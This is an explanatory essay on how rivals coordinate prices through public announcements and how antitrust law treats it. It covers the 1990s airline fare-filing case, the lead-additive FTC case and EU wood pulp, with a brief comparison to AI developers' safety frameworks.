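# Public announcements as a way for rivals to coordinate, from airline fare filings to AI safety frameworks

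## How rivals can coordinate without meeting, and what the law forbids

Firms that sell the same thing to the same customers share an interest in high prices, but each also has an interest in undercutting the others. When rivals together hold prices above the competitive level, economists call it collusion. The plainest way to collude is to meet in secret and agree. Rivals can also achieve some or all of the same effect by watching what the others do and say in public. Public announcements include an airline publishing next month's fares and a chief executive telling stock analysts that the company will cut production. Rivals can easily read or hear such statements, whoever they were meant for. Competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) is harsh on secret agreements to collude, but lawyers and economists have argued for more than sixty years about how it should treat coordination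 through public conduct.

### Two petrol stations

Carlton, Gertner and Rosenfield (1997) give a much-used example in *Communication Among Competitors*. Two petrol stations face each other across the main intersection of a small town. Their fuel, capacity and services are identical, so nearly every driver goes to the cheaper one. Both show their prices on large electronic signs, which the owners can change instantly and at no cost, and no third station can open. The three economists argue that one likely outcome is that both stations charge the price a single owner of both would choose.

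An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose fuel costs the stations $3.00 a gallon, the two earn the most together at a price of $3.40, and the town buys 1,000 gallons a day, half from each. Each station then earns $200 a day. If one owner drops to $3.38, every driver switches to that station, and it earns $380 a day until the other matches the price. After that, both earn $190 a day. If the rival takes a whole day to notice, the cut brings in an extra $180 and then costs $10 a day, which may well be worthwhile. If the rival sees the new sign and matches it within ten minutes, the cut brings in only an extra $1.25, which the owner loses over the next three hours, so neither owner cuts.

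A price rise can work in the same way. Suppose the most profitable joint price goes up to $3.50. One owner, the leader, posts it and waits. The other gains customers for a while, but knows that the leader will lower the price again unless they match it. The leader loses business only during the wait, and announcing the rise in advance can avoid even that loss. To test the rise without losing customers, an owner can hang out a banner on Wednesday reading "$3.50 from Monday" and take it down on Sunday if the other owner hasn't put up a similar one.

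Two owners can therefore post the same price of $3.50 for different reasons. If each is passing on a higher wholesale price, and would have done so whatever the other did, they are pricing independently. If each changes its price because it expects the other to do the same, their conduct is conscious parallelism. It becomes tacit coordination when that mutual understanding restrains competition without any exchange of promises. (Judges usually say "tacit collusion", and often treat it and conscious parallelism as the same thing.) If the owners telephone each other and settle on $3.50, they have made an agreement.

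It is unclear how often real firms can coordinate without talking to each other. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, distinguish starting a collusive arrangement from running it. Visible prices help firms run an arrangement because they expose cheating, but they help much less at the start, when firms could settle on any of several prices and any of several ways to punish a deviation. They think rivals could rarely do without some preliminary conversation, and they cite Canada, where investigators found that petrol retailers had phoned one another to fix prices and the timing of increases. The stations may still have pushed prices up somewhat before the calls by watching each other's signs.

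The example also depends heavily on the signs. Carlton and colleagues contrast the stations with two car dealers in the same town, who haggle over every sale. Neither dealer can see what the other actually charges, so a dealer whose sales fall may wrongly suspect the other of undercutting and lower prices in response.

### The agreement requirement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, prohibits every "contract", "combination" or "conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Page (2017) explains in *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* that courts read the three words together as meaning an agreement. The firms need not sign or even say anything to form one. The OECD's *Unilateral Disclosure of Information with Anticompetitive Effects (e.g. Through Press Announcements)* (2012) collects definitions from US case law, including "a conscious commitment to a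 common scheme". A court may infer such a commitment from what the firms did. Without an agreement, Section 1 does not apply, however high the firms' prices are.

In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1993) remarked in passing that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful", a phrase later judges have quoted ever since. The Court also doubted that tacit collusion works very well. It reasoned that firms with only each other's market behaviour to go by must rely on ambiguous signals, which are easy to misread, especially when conditions are changing or have no precedent. The cigarette maker Liggett had complained that a larger rival was selling generic cigarettes below cost to push Liggett's own prices back up. Liggett lost because it had not shown that its rival could expect to recover the losses from those sales.

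The remark did not decide *Brooke Group*, but fourteen years later it became part of the reasoning in a case about agreement, *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*. Telephone and internet subscribers had sued four regional carriers, which they said controlled at least 90 percent of local telephone service in the contiguous United States. The subscribers inferred a conspiracy because the carriers had all obstructed new entrants and stayed out of one another's territories. They also cited a statement by the chief executive of one carrier, Qwest, that competing in a neighbour's territory might turn "a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". Justice Souter (2007) wrote for the Court that this was not enough. A complaint must contain enough facts, which the judge takes as true at that stage, "to suggest that an agreement was made", and parallel conduct that could just as well be independent does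 not suggest one. Plaintiffs need not show that an agreement is probable, but they must give reasonable grounds to expect that the defendants' files and testimony will reveal one. Both sides accepted that it would be enough, for example, to allege that several competitors had made complex and unprecedented changes to their pricing structures at the very same time, for no other discernible reason.

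Plaintiffs need stronger evidence as a case goes on. To reach a jury, they need evidence that tends to rule out independent action. Lawyers call evidence beyond the parallel conduct itself a "plus factor". Customers of the US mobile carriers were allowed to proceed with a claim that the carriers had conspired over the price of text messages, but after three years of gathering evidence they did not have enough to reach a jury. According to Justia's summary of *Aircraft Check Servs. Co. v. Verizon Wireless* (2015), the appeals court expected competing firms to track one another's pricing closely and often to imitate it.

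If a court finds an agreement, it can judge it in two ways. Some agreements are illegal per se, which means the court condemns them without asking what effect they had and rejects any defence that the price was fair or that competition had become ruinous. The standard example is a secret cartel to fix prices. The court judges most other agreements under the rule of reason, by examining what the practice did to prices and output in that market. Carlton and colleagues want to keep the per se rule for practices that almost certainly do only harm, that would be costly to investigate one by one, and that a court can define clearly enough for companies to know what to avoid. They think posting prices where rivals can read them does not qualify, because it also helps buyers. Carlton had advised the airlines in the government's case over their computerised fare filings, so he had an interest in this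 argument, but the distinction between per se illegality and the rule of reason is ordinary law.

### Turner, Posner and the missing remedy

To a customer, the requirement of an agreement can look arbitrary. The driver pays the same $3.50 whether or not the owners spoke. The OECD notes that economists judge collusion by its effect on price and output, and by that measure a tacit arrangement can do as much harm as a cartel.

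The antitrust scholar Donald Turner defended the distinction in 1962, arguing that a seller who considers its competitors' probable reactions is behaving rationally and should not count as a conspirator for doing so. He also doubted that courts could find a remedy, and later judges have emphasized that doubt. In 1988 a federal appeals court conceded that interdependent pricing is undesirable, but asked how anyone could order a firm to set its prices without considering what competitors would probably do.

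Richard Posner, then a young law professor, took the other side at the end of the 1960s, arguing that tacit collusion could in some circumstances be an agreement within the meaning of Section 1. He kept this view for decades, and as a judge in 2002 he wrote that the statute's wording was broad enough to cover an agreement reached without any actual communication. In a 2013 book, the law professor Louis Kaplow argued again for attacking such pricing directly. He singled out Posner's early article for praise, according to Panner (2018), who represented Verizon in the text-messaging litigation. But Posner changed his mind, and in a 2014 review of Kaplow's book he conceded that he "didn't sufficiently appreciate the force of Turner's doubts" about a remedy. A year later he wrote the opinion in the text-messaging case, which concluded, as quoted by the legal news site FindLaw, "Collusion is illegal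 only when based on agreement."

Turner's position has prevailed in the courts, but the argument about remedies is weaker in some settings than in others. A judge can order a station owner to stop telling a rival about next month's prices, though not to ignore the sign across the road. Page uses this difference to define a "tacit agreement", a category between mere interdependence and an exchange of promises. In a tacit agreement, rivals make their intentions known by some means that does customers no real good, and then act accordingly, so that conduct takes the place of a spoken acceptance. His leading example is *United States v. Foley*, a 1979 criminal case in which competing estate agents met privately, talked about the need to charge more, and each indicated an intention to do so. The convictions stood although nobody had promised anything.

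Judges disagree about whether this middle category exists. In *Twombly* the Court referred to an agreement "tacit or express", but also asked for signs of a "preceding agreement", which sounds like a promise made in advance. One federal trial judge has called the word "tacit" a slip. But in a 2011 case about petrol stations on the island of Martha's Vineyard, the federal appeals court in Boston said that tacit agreements fall under the Act. It ruled for the stations anyway, because the evidence was entirely consistent with lawful parallel pricing.

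### One statement, several audiences

*Foley* was a fairly easy case because the talk was private, but public statements are harder to judge. In an example from Carlton and colleagues, a maker of memory chips predicts a ten-month glut, and several producers then idle their factories. They use it to show that the word "agreement" does little to settle such cases. Customers who read the prediction can put off their orders. Investors revise their profit forecasts for the company, suppliers of materials plan for a slack year, and rivals learn that one producer expects too much capacity and may be about to cut its own. The company cannot easily inform customers, investors and suppliers without also informing rivals. Where prices are posted online, a competitor can always pose as a shopper to see them.

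A ban would therefore do buyers some harm. Studies of professions and trades where the law once forbade price advertising have generally found that prices fell when the bans ended. The OECD adds that a firm bent on collusion has good reason to avoid publicity, since a private message is cheaper, more precise and does not alert the authorities. But some public statements do little for buyers, and the OECD's test is whether the firm has made a commitment to its customers. Buyers can plan around a price rise that is certain to happen, but one that the firm will withdraw unless its rivals announce the same is of little use to them, and it lets the rivals work towards a common price at no risk. Page finds private communications more suspect than public ones, and statements about future conduct more suspect than statements about the present. An advance public announcement is hard to classify on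 this basis because it is public but concerns the future.

If a firm invites its rivals to restrain competition and none of them responds, there is no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, can still act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition". It has used that power against invitations to collude, including some that executives made on calls with stock analysts. Telling an invitation from ordinary corporate talk takes judgement. The OECD looks for content that customers don't need, such as references to particular competitors, or for more detail than the stated purpose requires. Other signs are threats of a price war and conditional statements that make the firm's future conduct depend on what its rivals do.

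European law is broader because it forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements. The EU's Court of Justice has defined a concerted practice as coordination between firms that stops short of an agreement but "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". It can be enough for one firm to privately reveal its plans to a competitor that accepts the information. The European Commission advised in its 2010 guidelines that a genuinely public announcement generally is not a concerted practice, but it did not rule one out when competitors respond with announcements of their own and adjust them to one another.

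### Why compare an AI safety framework with a price announcement?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches them. Safeguards cost money and can delay a product, so a developer that adopts them alone may lose customers to one that does not, much as the first station to post $3.50 loses drivers until the second follows. Because the framework is public, competitors can learn from it where the developer plans to hold back, as can customers, investors and governments. Some frameworks also contain a clause that makes the developer's safeguards depend on what its competitors do. People who fear a race between developers may hope that each will match the others' caution, but an antitrust lawyer may notice that competitors are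 telling one another about future limits on what they sell. The comparison with petrol stations is weakest on verification, because anyone can check a posted price from across the road, while a rival may have no way of seeing whether a developer has applied the safeguards it promised. In that respect, AI developers are closer to the two car dealers.

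## The airline fare-filing case

In the late 1980s, a US airline could publish a higher fare with a starting date some weeks away, see whether its rivals published the same fare, and withdraw it if they did not. Airlines could do this on thousands of routes at once through the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP, later ATPCO), whose computers collected fares from virtually every US airline and distributed them to the industry. On 21 December 1992 the Department of Justice sued ATP and eight airlines, alleging that they had used the system to fix prices. All nine settled without a trial, so most of the evidence about the practice comes from the government's side. The law required the government to explain each settlement to the public, and its two explanations describe the filings in detail. The first is the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992), and the second is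 in its *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al., Proposed Final Judgment* (1994).

### What a filing held and who read it

ATP belonged to the airlines that used it, including all eight defendants, several of which had seats on its board. At least once every weekday, each airline sent ATP its fare changes, and ATP sent the processed changes to the airlines and other subscribers, including the computer reservation systems that travel agents used to look up fares and book seats.

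For each fare, a filing listed a code for the type of ticket (such as "F" for first class or "Y" for full coach), the price, the rules and the routing. The rules set, for example, how far ahead a passenger had to book and the penalty for changing an itinerary. The routing could limit a fare to passengers who changed planes at a particular airport. ATP did not collect the number of seats on sale at each fare, which each airline adjusted continuously on its own.

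An airline could also attach up to two footnotes to a fare, and these became central to the case. A footnote could contain a first ticket date, when the fare was due to go on sale, or a last ticket date, when it was due to end. It could also contain travel dates, which limited when passengers could fly. Each footnote had a short code, such as "A" or "32", called a footnote designator. An airline could put the same code on fares for several routes to show that it meant them to go together. The ticket dates did not bind the airline, which could move them earlier or later, or withdraw a fare before it ever went on sale.

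Airlines, or contractors working for them, ran the data through programs that produced detailed daily reports. An airline's pricing staff could use these reports to identify a rival's planned fare increases and see which ones shared a footnote code. Travel agents' screens showed only one route at a time, usually for a particular flight on a particular day, and omitted the footnote codes. Because of this difference, the Department called the exchange "essentially private", although ATP distributed its data well beyond the airlines.

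### Raising a fare before anyone can buy it

Suppose airlines A, B and C all charge $200 on the same group of routes, and A wants to charge $240. The table shows one way they could settle on a higher fare. The fares and days are invented, but the government's statements describe each kind of filing. A "hub" is an airport where an airline's passengers from many cities change planes, and where the airline usually has a large share of the traffic and earns its best profits.

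| Day | What the airlines file | What passengers pay on these routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A files a $240 fare with a first ticket date of day 15, and puts a last ticket date of day 14 on its $200 fare | $200 |
| 2 | B files $220 instead, with the same first ticket date. C files nothing | $200 |
| 9 | A changes its proposal to $220. A and B both put their dates back by a week, so that $200 ends on day 21 and $220 starts on day 22 | $200 |
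| 10 | A files a very low fare on a route from C's hub. It has the same last ticket date and footnote code as A's $200 fares | $200 |
| 12 | C files $220, starting on day 22. A withdraws the low fare on C's route | $200 |
| 22 | All three airlines stop selling at $200 | $220 |

Passengers on these routes can buy a $200 ticket from any of the three airlines until day 22, so no airline loses customers by proposing an increase. If C had held out, A and B could have postponed the increase again or dropped it. Passengers can buy the low fare on C's route, however, so A has to accept any revenue it loses on that fare.

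Real exchanges could last several weeks and involve thousands of routes. An airline that disliked a proposal could respond with a different price, add or remove routes, or accept an increase it did not want on some routes in exchange for one it wanted on others. The airlines called postponing the ticket dates "rolling" them. In a document the government obtained, a Continental employee explained that with ticket dates an increase could be "delayed again and again until we have the full cooperation of all participating . . . carriers".

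Airlines could end discounts in much the same way. Each put a last ticket date on the discount it wanted to end, and kept changing the date until every airline showed the same one. When only one airline objected to a rival's discount, it needed something to trade. It could file a low fare on one of the rival's profitable routes, with a last ticket date only a few days away, and in effect offer to remove that fare if the rival removed the discount. To make the link clear, it could give both fares the same price and footnote code.

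### Dallas to Chicago, April 1989

The Department of Justice illustrated this kind of trade with an exchange between American and Delta in April 1989. American had hubs in Dallas and Chicago and offered discount fares between them on a few flights each day. Delta saw the discounts and decided to offer them on all its flights between the two cities, because demand for its flights was low.

American responded with three filings:

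- Between Dallas and Chicago, it matched Delta by extending the discount to all of its own flights, but with a last ticket date only a few days away.
- On the same route, it filed the discount again for two flights only, with a first ticket date in the future.
- Between Dallas and Atlanta, both of them Delta hubs, it filed fares at the same dollar amounts as the Dallas–Chicago discounts, with the same footnote code and the same last ticket date.

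The Department thought American was offering to withdraw the Atlanta fares if, and only if, Delta restricted its Chicago discounts. A Delta pricing employee noticed the matching amounts and footnotes, and called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta then withdrew its Dallas–Chicago discounts and filed new ones limited to two specific flights. American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. The Department said the price of a round trip between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travellers.

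The exchange is a strong candidate for what Page calls a tacit agreement. American did not need identical footnotes to compete for passengers between Dallas and Atlanta, and passengers could not see the footnote codes. If American had meant the last ticket date as information for customers, it also had little reason to ignore the date once Delta gave way. Still, Delta may have acted without an agreement. It may simply have seen that its Chicago discounts had provoked cheap fares on a route it cared about, and decided that the discounts were no longer worth it. The employee's note shows that Delta understood the connection, but not that it promised anything.

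### The complaint

The defendants were ATP and eight airlines: American, United, Delta, Northwest, USAir, Continental, Trans World Airlines and Alaska. The Department of Justice sued them after a three-year investigation. In the department's press release of 21 December 1992, *Justice Department Files Price Fixing Suit Against Eight Airlines*, J. Mark Gidley, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, said that the airlines had conducted "an elaborate dialogue with one another about future fares".

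The complaint had two counts, both under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. In one, the Department alleged a series of price-fixing agreements from at least April 1988 until at least May 1990, which it considered illegal per se. It said it had identified more than fifty agreements covering hundreds of pairs of cities, from New York and Chicago to Klamath Falls, Oregon, and Tampa, Florida. One of the agreements affected 400 markets. Jonathan Baker, an economist working for the government, estimated that passengers in just 29 of those markets had paid at least $11 million more than they would have without the agreement. That figure was never tested at trial. Economists have since tried to measure how the case affected fares.

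The other count alleged that, from at least April 1988 up to the date of the complaint, the airlines and ATP had agreed to run the fare exchange in a way that made coordination unnecessarily easy. The Department asked for this count to be judged under the rule of reason. It was easier for the government in practice than the price-fixing count, which required showing that particular filings amounted to particular bargains. The airlines had plainly agreed with one another to own and use ATP, so the remaining dispute was whether the arrangement did more harm than good.

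The Department's argument on that point starts with how airlines differ from two identical petrol stations. Airlines often prefer different prices because their costs vary by route, and one may fly nonstop from its hub where another makes passengers change planes. There are also thousands of routes, and fares change constantly. An airline that sees a rival cut a fare may not know whether the rival wants more passengers or is punishing somebody for a price cut elsewhere, and a wrong guess can set off further cuts. Ticket dates let the airlines find a fare they would all accept, without losing sales in the meantime. Footnote codes let an airline mark a low fare as a punishment, so that its target understood and the others did not join in.

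The Department of Justice accepted that some coordination was inevitable because many routes had few competitors and fares had to be public. It objected to the additional coordination that ATP's dates and codes made possible.

### What the decrees banned and what stayed lawful

United and USAir settled on the day the government sued, and a judge entered a consent decree against them on 1 November 1993. The other six airlines and ATP agreed to a nearly identical decree on 17 March 1994. It became final on 10 August and was to last ten years. Each defendant had to appoint an antitrust compliance officer. Staff who worked on fares had to certify every year that they had read the decree and understood that breaking it could lead to a conviction for criminal contempt.

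The decrees banned first ticket dates completely. If an airline published a fare, customers had to be able to buy it. They also banned last ticket dates, with some exceptions, and any other information about planned fares, so that the airlines could not simply continue the negotiation through detailed press releases. Several clauses dealt with substitutes that the airlines might have tried:

- codes that linked fares on different routes, and footnotes that were empty or duplicated one another;
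- fare codes with a hidden meaning, such as letters identifying a rival;
- fares that were technically on sale but that no sensible customer would choose, such as a $220 fare listed beside an otherwise identical $200 one until rivals also listed $220.

ATP could no longer distribute fares with first ticket dates. It also could not show the airlines each other's changes before the reservation systems received them, or more often than at least one of those systems updated its own data.

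An airline could still give the closing date of a sale if it advertised the date in general media or mass mailings that would reach a meaningful number of likely customers. It could also match certain sale fares of other airlines, including their closing dates, without advertising them. The 1994 decree widened this exception somewhat, for example by letting the defendants match a sale fare from an airline that was not part of the case.

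Airlines were still allowed to send current fares through ATP and to sell tickets in summer for travel in winter. They could say publicly that rising costs would probably push fares up, as long as they gave no dates and no amounts for particular routes. They could also consider all publicly available information about rivals' fares when setting their own, which is consistent with Turner's doubts about a remedy.

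American had refused the decree that United and USAir accepted, partly because it thought its practices were legal and partly because it could not tell which similar practices the decree covered. Its lawyer, Michael Doyle, therefore sent the Department a letter on 21 January 1994 listing examples, and an official confirmed how the government would treat them. In one example, an airline raises fares by 10 percent at noon on a Friday, and the new fares go on sale that afternoon. On Saturday a rival raises its fares on the same routes by 5 percent. By Sunday both have withdrawn their increases. The next Friday the first airline raises its fares by 5 percent, the rival matches the increase on Saturday, and both keep the higher fares.

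The government said the decree did not prohibit this, even as a regular pattern. Customers could buy the higher fares while they lasted, so the airline that went first risked losing sales for at least 24 hours. It would have risked nothing if it had filed the fares with a future first ticket date. But an airline can keep the loss small by raising fares on a quiet weekend, and the two airlines in the example still exchange a proposal and a counterproposal before settling on a price.

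Doyle also asked about low fares used as retaliation. An airline offers a $101 fare on a route that matters to a rival. The rival matches it and also offers $101 on a route that matters to the first airline, then withdraws both fares after a day. The next day the first airline withdraws its original $101 fare too. This is close to what American and Delta did in 1989, but without the ticket dates and matching footnotes. The government had presented the 1989 exchange as a price-fixing agreement, yet it told Doyle that it had "no present intention" of challenging the $101 version under the decree or the antitrust laws, given the circumstances of the airline industry. The difference was that the 1989 exchange used devices that had no real purpose except to communicate, though the effect on fares might be the same in both cases.

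### The airlines' defence and the public's objections

The decrees were settlements without any admission, so no court decided whether the airlines had broken the law. When Judge Harris (1993) approved the United and USAir decree in *United States v. Airline Tariff Pub. Co*, he noted that the government's chances of proving its case were irrelevant. He had only to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest, and he owed the government considerable deference on that question. American still denied that it had done anything unlawful, and said it was settling to avoid the burden and expense of litigation and because of the assurances in the Doyle letter.

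Announcing fares early also had an innocent origin, since at one time before deregulation airlines had to file fare changes in advance so that regulators could review them. In a reply to a member of the public, printed in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), an official acknowledged that this history would have made it considerably harder to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the airlines intended to fix prices. This was one reason the government brought a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower. The official said the government was confident it could "easily" have met that standard.

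The main argument for ticket dates was that they helped customers. More than 700 people and organisations commented on the United and USAir settlement, and the overwhelming majority opposed it. Travel agents, consumer groups, individual travellers and the House Committee on Public Works and Transportation said that without advance dates fares would become less predictable and customers would lose useful information. They also said travel agents would serve customers less well and lose their goodwill. The airlines that had not yet settled added that the decree would put small carriers at a disadvantage and raise advertising costs. Harris rejected both of the airlines' points because the decree had little effect on ATP's costs and no airline had to use last ticket dates.

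The government replied that the dates were too unreliable to help anyone. According to the Department of Justice's 1994 statement, ticket dates were wrong 54 percent of the time. In 28 percent of cases a fare was still on sale fifteen or more days after its last ticket date, and in 13 percent the airline withdrew it early. The airlines also had no consistent policy on how much notice to give.

These figures show that the dates were poor forecasts, but the dates may still have been useful to customers. For someone deciding whether to wait until Thursday to buy a cheap fare, the most important error is an early withdrawal, which happened at most about one time in eight. A fare that stays on sale longer than promised does the customer little harm beyond an unnecessary rush. But an airline could stop releasing seats at the discount fare without withdrawing it, and these figures would not capture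 that. The government pointed out that airlines could protect customers better by guaranteeing the fare at the time of reservation, which the decree allowed.

The second settlement drew one comment, from Michael London, a traveller in Texas who also owned shares in one of the airlines. He wrote that his travel agent used to search the computer for reduced fares that would start later, and he planned his trips around them. The official answered that airlines could still publish cheaper fares for travel on particular days, as long as the tickets were already on sale. That would have met much of London's need, but it would not have helped travellers who wanted to know about a sale before it opened.

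London's letter is also relevant to whether the airlines acted in secret. ATP sent its data to the reservation systems, and at least one travel agent was finding future fares there, so the announcements were public in the ordinary sense. The government answered that an agent could see a future fare but could not see the footnote codes or sort the filings, and so had little way of telling whether the fare would ever go on sale. On this view, an announcement can be public even if only competitors can understand part of it.

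Harris wrote that both sides' positions had "surface merit" and that he was dealing with "theories and probabilities". He gave some weight to the airlines' experience. United, USAir and American had followed most of the decree's terms since early 1993, as had Southwest and America West, which were not defendants, with little sign of harm to the airlines or travel agents. This was useful evidence against the more alarming predictions, but it covered only about nine months and did not show whether customers were better off.

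### American in 2004 and JetBlue in 2023

On 6 August 2004, four days before the ten-year decree expired, the government accused American of breaking it. The Department of Justice's *Petition of the United States for an Order to Show Cause* describes how American made passengers on certain fares book four days further ahead. This was in effect a price rise, since it made the fares harder to use. But American applied the new rule only to trips beginning after a future date that had no connection with a season, a special event or a new service. Passengers flying sooner could still book under the old rule, so American had much less business to lose while it waited for the other airlines to follow.

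They did not match it, and American then filed low fares on routes from their hubs. Some of these had footnotes with the same travel dates as the stricter fares, even though the dates meant little or nothing to passengers. The travel dates thus served the same purpose as the earlier first ticket dates and footnote codes. In 1992, the government had said that the decree would stop airlines from using travel dates this way. The petition also accused American of publishing cheaper fares without cancelling more expensive ones with the same rules and seats.

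American settled without admitting anything and paid $3 million. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Settlement Agreement and Order* (2004) barred it for seven years from using travel dates to start or match a fare increase. The order's definition of an increase includes the condition that American should reasonably know the change would lose it ticket sales unless other airlines matched. The order also barred American from attaching travel dates to a "cross market initiative", defined as a low fare on a route important to a rival, filed because the rival has cut a fare or failed to follow a rise. American could still begin such initiatives without travel dates, as the Doyle letter had indicated ten years earlier, and could use travel dates for real seasons and holidays.

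Fare signaling came up again in late 2023, when the government went to court to stop JetBlue from buying Spirit, a low-cost rival. The government argued, among other things, that the remaining airlines would find it easier to coordinate without Spirit. *JetBlue-Spirit trial revives DOJ claim over air-fare collusion*, a Bloomberg report carried by Air Freight News, describes "flashing", in which an airline changes a fare in ATPCO's database and quickly cancels the change to get a competitor's attention. Gautam Gowrisankaran, a Columbia University economist who testified for the government, said that a fare cut of this kind may look good for consumers, but the airline means it as a message to the competitor to "back off and raise prices".

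The government gave two examples from February 2020. In one, JetBlue noticed that Southwest was charging less between Boston and Baltimore, and allegedly flashed a fare to point this out. In the other, JetBlue staff wrote in an email that they would add and then cancel a fare to "flash American", which was cheaper between Boston and Philadelphia. Their manager, Evan Jarashow, denied that his team was trying to signal about prices, and said he remembered no other instance. In an earlier case, he had testified that pointing out a price difference "could be a reason" for adding a fare and quickly cancelling it. The email is good evidence that some JetBlue staff knew the technique and had a word for it. Two examples from a single month cannot show how common it was or whether it raised fares.

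The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2023) listed flashing, tags in fare codes and cross-market initiatives as forms of signalling. The 1994 decree had banned such tags, while the Doyle letter had left cross-market initiatives alone. The letter's assurances depended on customers being able to buy the fares, and in its weekend examples the airline risked losing sales for at least a day. A fare that an airline cancels within hours would not have met that standard. By 2020, however, the decree and the later order against American had both expired, and JetBlue had not been a defendant in the original case. According to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, the court blocked the merger in January 2024 because it would reduce competition in the low-cost carrier market. The court was judging the merger's likely effects, so it did not need to decide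 whether anyone had colluded through the fare database in 2020.

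## Price rises announced in advance in other industries

Passengers could see only part of what the airlines filed. In other industries, firms have announced price rises directly to customers or in the press, which makes it easier to argue that the announcements were meant for customers. A US court accepted that argument for two makers of a petrol additive in 1984, and the European Court of Justice accepted a version of it for wood pulp producers in 1993. The European Commission doubted it in a container shipping case that ended in 2016 with binding commitments.

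### Lead additives for petrol

Oil refiners used to add lead compounds to petrol to stop engines from "knocking", which happens when the fuel ignites too early. In 1974 four US companies made the compounds. Du Pont had 38 percent of the market, Ethyl had 34 percent, and PPG and Nalco shared the rest. From 1975 almost all new cars needed unleaded petrol, and use of the compounds fell from more than a billion pounds in weight in 1974 to about 400 million in 1980. The makers had spare capacity, which would normally push prices down. Yet 24 of their 30 list price changes between 1974 and 1979 were increases. Rising costs explain part of this, since most of the increases followed a rise in the price of raw lead.

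The makers gave their customers 30 days' notice of an increase, usually because their contracts required it. Du Pont or Ethyl typically announced first, normally with a few days more than 30, so that the other makers had time to decide and still give their own customers 30 days' notice. If Ethyl announced on 1 March that its price would rise on 31 March, a rival that took until 4 March to decide could not charge the new price before 3 April, and Ethyl would charge more than that rival for three days. If Ethyl chose 4 April instead, all four makers could raise their prices on the same day, as they did in 20 of the 24 increases.

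Executives were fairly open about this. *Opinion of the Commission* (Pertschuk, 1983), the Federal Trade Commission's ruling on the case, quotes a former Du Pont marketing director. He testified that the extra days ensured every customer got the full 30 days, but were also "an interval which gave our competitors a chance to respond". If competitors did not respond, Ethyl's standard plan was to withdraw the increase.

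In March 1977 Ethyl and Du Pont announced increases of different sizes at the same time. An Ethyl memo noted that "competition must reply by Friday". *The Oil Daily* then quoted an Ethyl spokesman as saying that the company had no immediate plans to adjust its price further, and a day later Du Pont reduced its increase to match Ethyl's. In April Ethyl announced another increase, and the other three makers matched it by the date Ethyl had noted internally as their deadline. List prices rose by about 4 percent in two months, and no maker charged a higher list price than the others at any point.

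That August, Du Pont's lawyers were worried about antitrust liability, and the company gave only 31 days' notice of its next increase. Ethyl announced a smaller increase with a different starting date, and Du Pont had to come down again. Du Pont's marketing manager said the company then went back to longer notice "so as to provide time to test what the competitive reaction would be". This is the closest the case comes to an experiment on the effect of longer notice, but it is only one episode, and Ethyl might have preferred a smaller increase anyway.

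The FTC brought its case in 1979 under Section 5 of the FTC Act and did not claim that the makers had agreed on anything. It argued that giving advance notice of price increases was a facilitating practice, meaning one that makes it easier for rivals to start or keep coordinating. It also challenged promises that no customer would pay more than another, and prices that included delivery. In 1983 the commissioners ruled against Du Pont and Ethyl by three votes to one. They ordered the two companies to stop announcing increases earlier than their contracts required, but did not object to the 30 days' notice in those contracts.

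They did not object to press releases either. All four makers had issued them until 1977, and they read one another's closely. When the *Wall Street Journal* printed the wrong date for a Du Pont increase, PPG matched the wrong date. Refiners who received notice of an increase also telephoned the other makers to look for a better price, so in a market with about 150 buyers, telling customers largely informed rivals too. In 18 of the 24 increases, at least one competitor first heard the news from a customer, usually within a day. The makers went on matching one another after they gave up press releases, and the Commission concluded that the releases had added little.

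The companies' main defence was that notice let refiners order extra supplies at the old price, and refiners who testified generally liked having it. Pertschuk answered that the saving was limited because the compounds were awkward to transport and store, and Du Pont's internal guidelines limited early orders to four to six weeks' normal supply. He also thought the same practice had already made the old price too high. The customers were in effect comparing notice with no notice, when they should have compared it with the lower prices they might have paid if the makers had found it harder to coordinate. This is a reasonable point about customer testimony in general, but the Commission could not say how much refiners had ordered early, so it was weighing a benefit of unknown size against a harm it had only inferred.

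The Second Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the order in *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C* (1984). Judge Mansfield wrote that where firms have no agreement, even a tacit one, the FTC needs some sign of oppressive conduct before it can call a practice unfair, such as evidence that the firm meant to restrict competition or had no independent, legitimate business reason for the practice. The court thought the makers had plenty of legitimate reasons. Advance notice helped refiners plan their purchases, and Ethyl had introduced it before 1948, while it still had no competitors to signal to. The court also doubted that the practices had done much harm, since Nalco sold more than 80 percent of its output at a discount and Du Pont and Ethyl competed through free services. Judge Lumbard agreed that the FTC had not proved harm, but would have left open how far Section 5 reaches.

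The point about Ethyl's history is stronger for the 30 days than for the extra days because, according to Pertschuk, Ethyl apparently gave only 30 days while it was alone in the market, and the extra days came later. The executives' testimony also looks much like the evidence of purpose that Mansfield asked for. The court's reasoning was stronger on harm. One expert witness told the FTC that a ban would have little effect because the makers would find another way to match prices. He may well have been right, since customers passed on the news within hours.

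### Wood pulp

European paper makers bought much of their wood pulp, the raw material of paper, from abroad. In 1984 the European Commission decided that a group of foreign pulp producers had coordinated their prices. Canadian, Finnish and US producers and two trade associations asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision (Puttler 2017, *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö v. Commission of the European Communities*).

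A few weeks before each quarter, or sometimes only days, producers told their customers and agents what they wanted to charge for that quarter. The trade press generally printed the prices too. Producers often announced the same price within a short time of one another, which the Commission took as evidence that they were acting together.

The Court appointed economic experts, who found that the announcements had begun at the buyers' request. Paper makers wanted to know their costs in advance, while producers did not want to be stuck with an old price in a rising market. A price that lasted three months was a compromise. Under the long-term contracts usual in the trade, a producer could not charge a customer more than its announced price during the quarter, but the customer could bargain for less.

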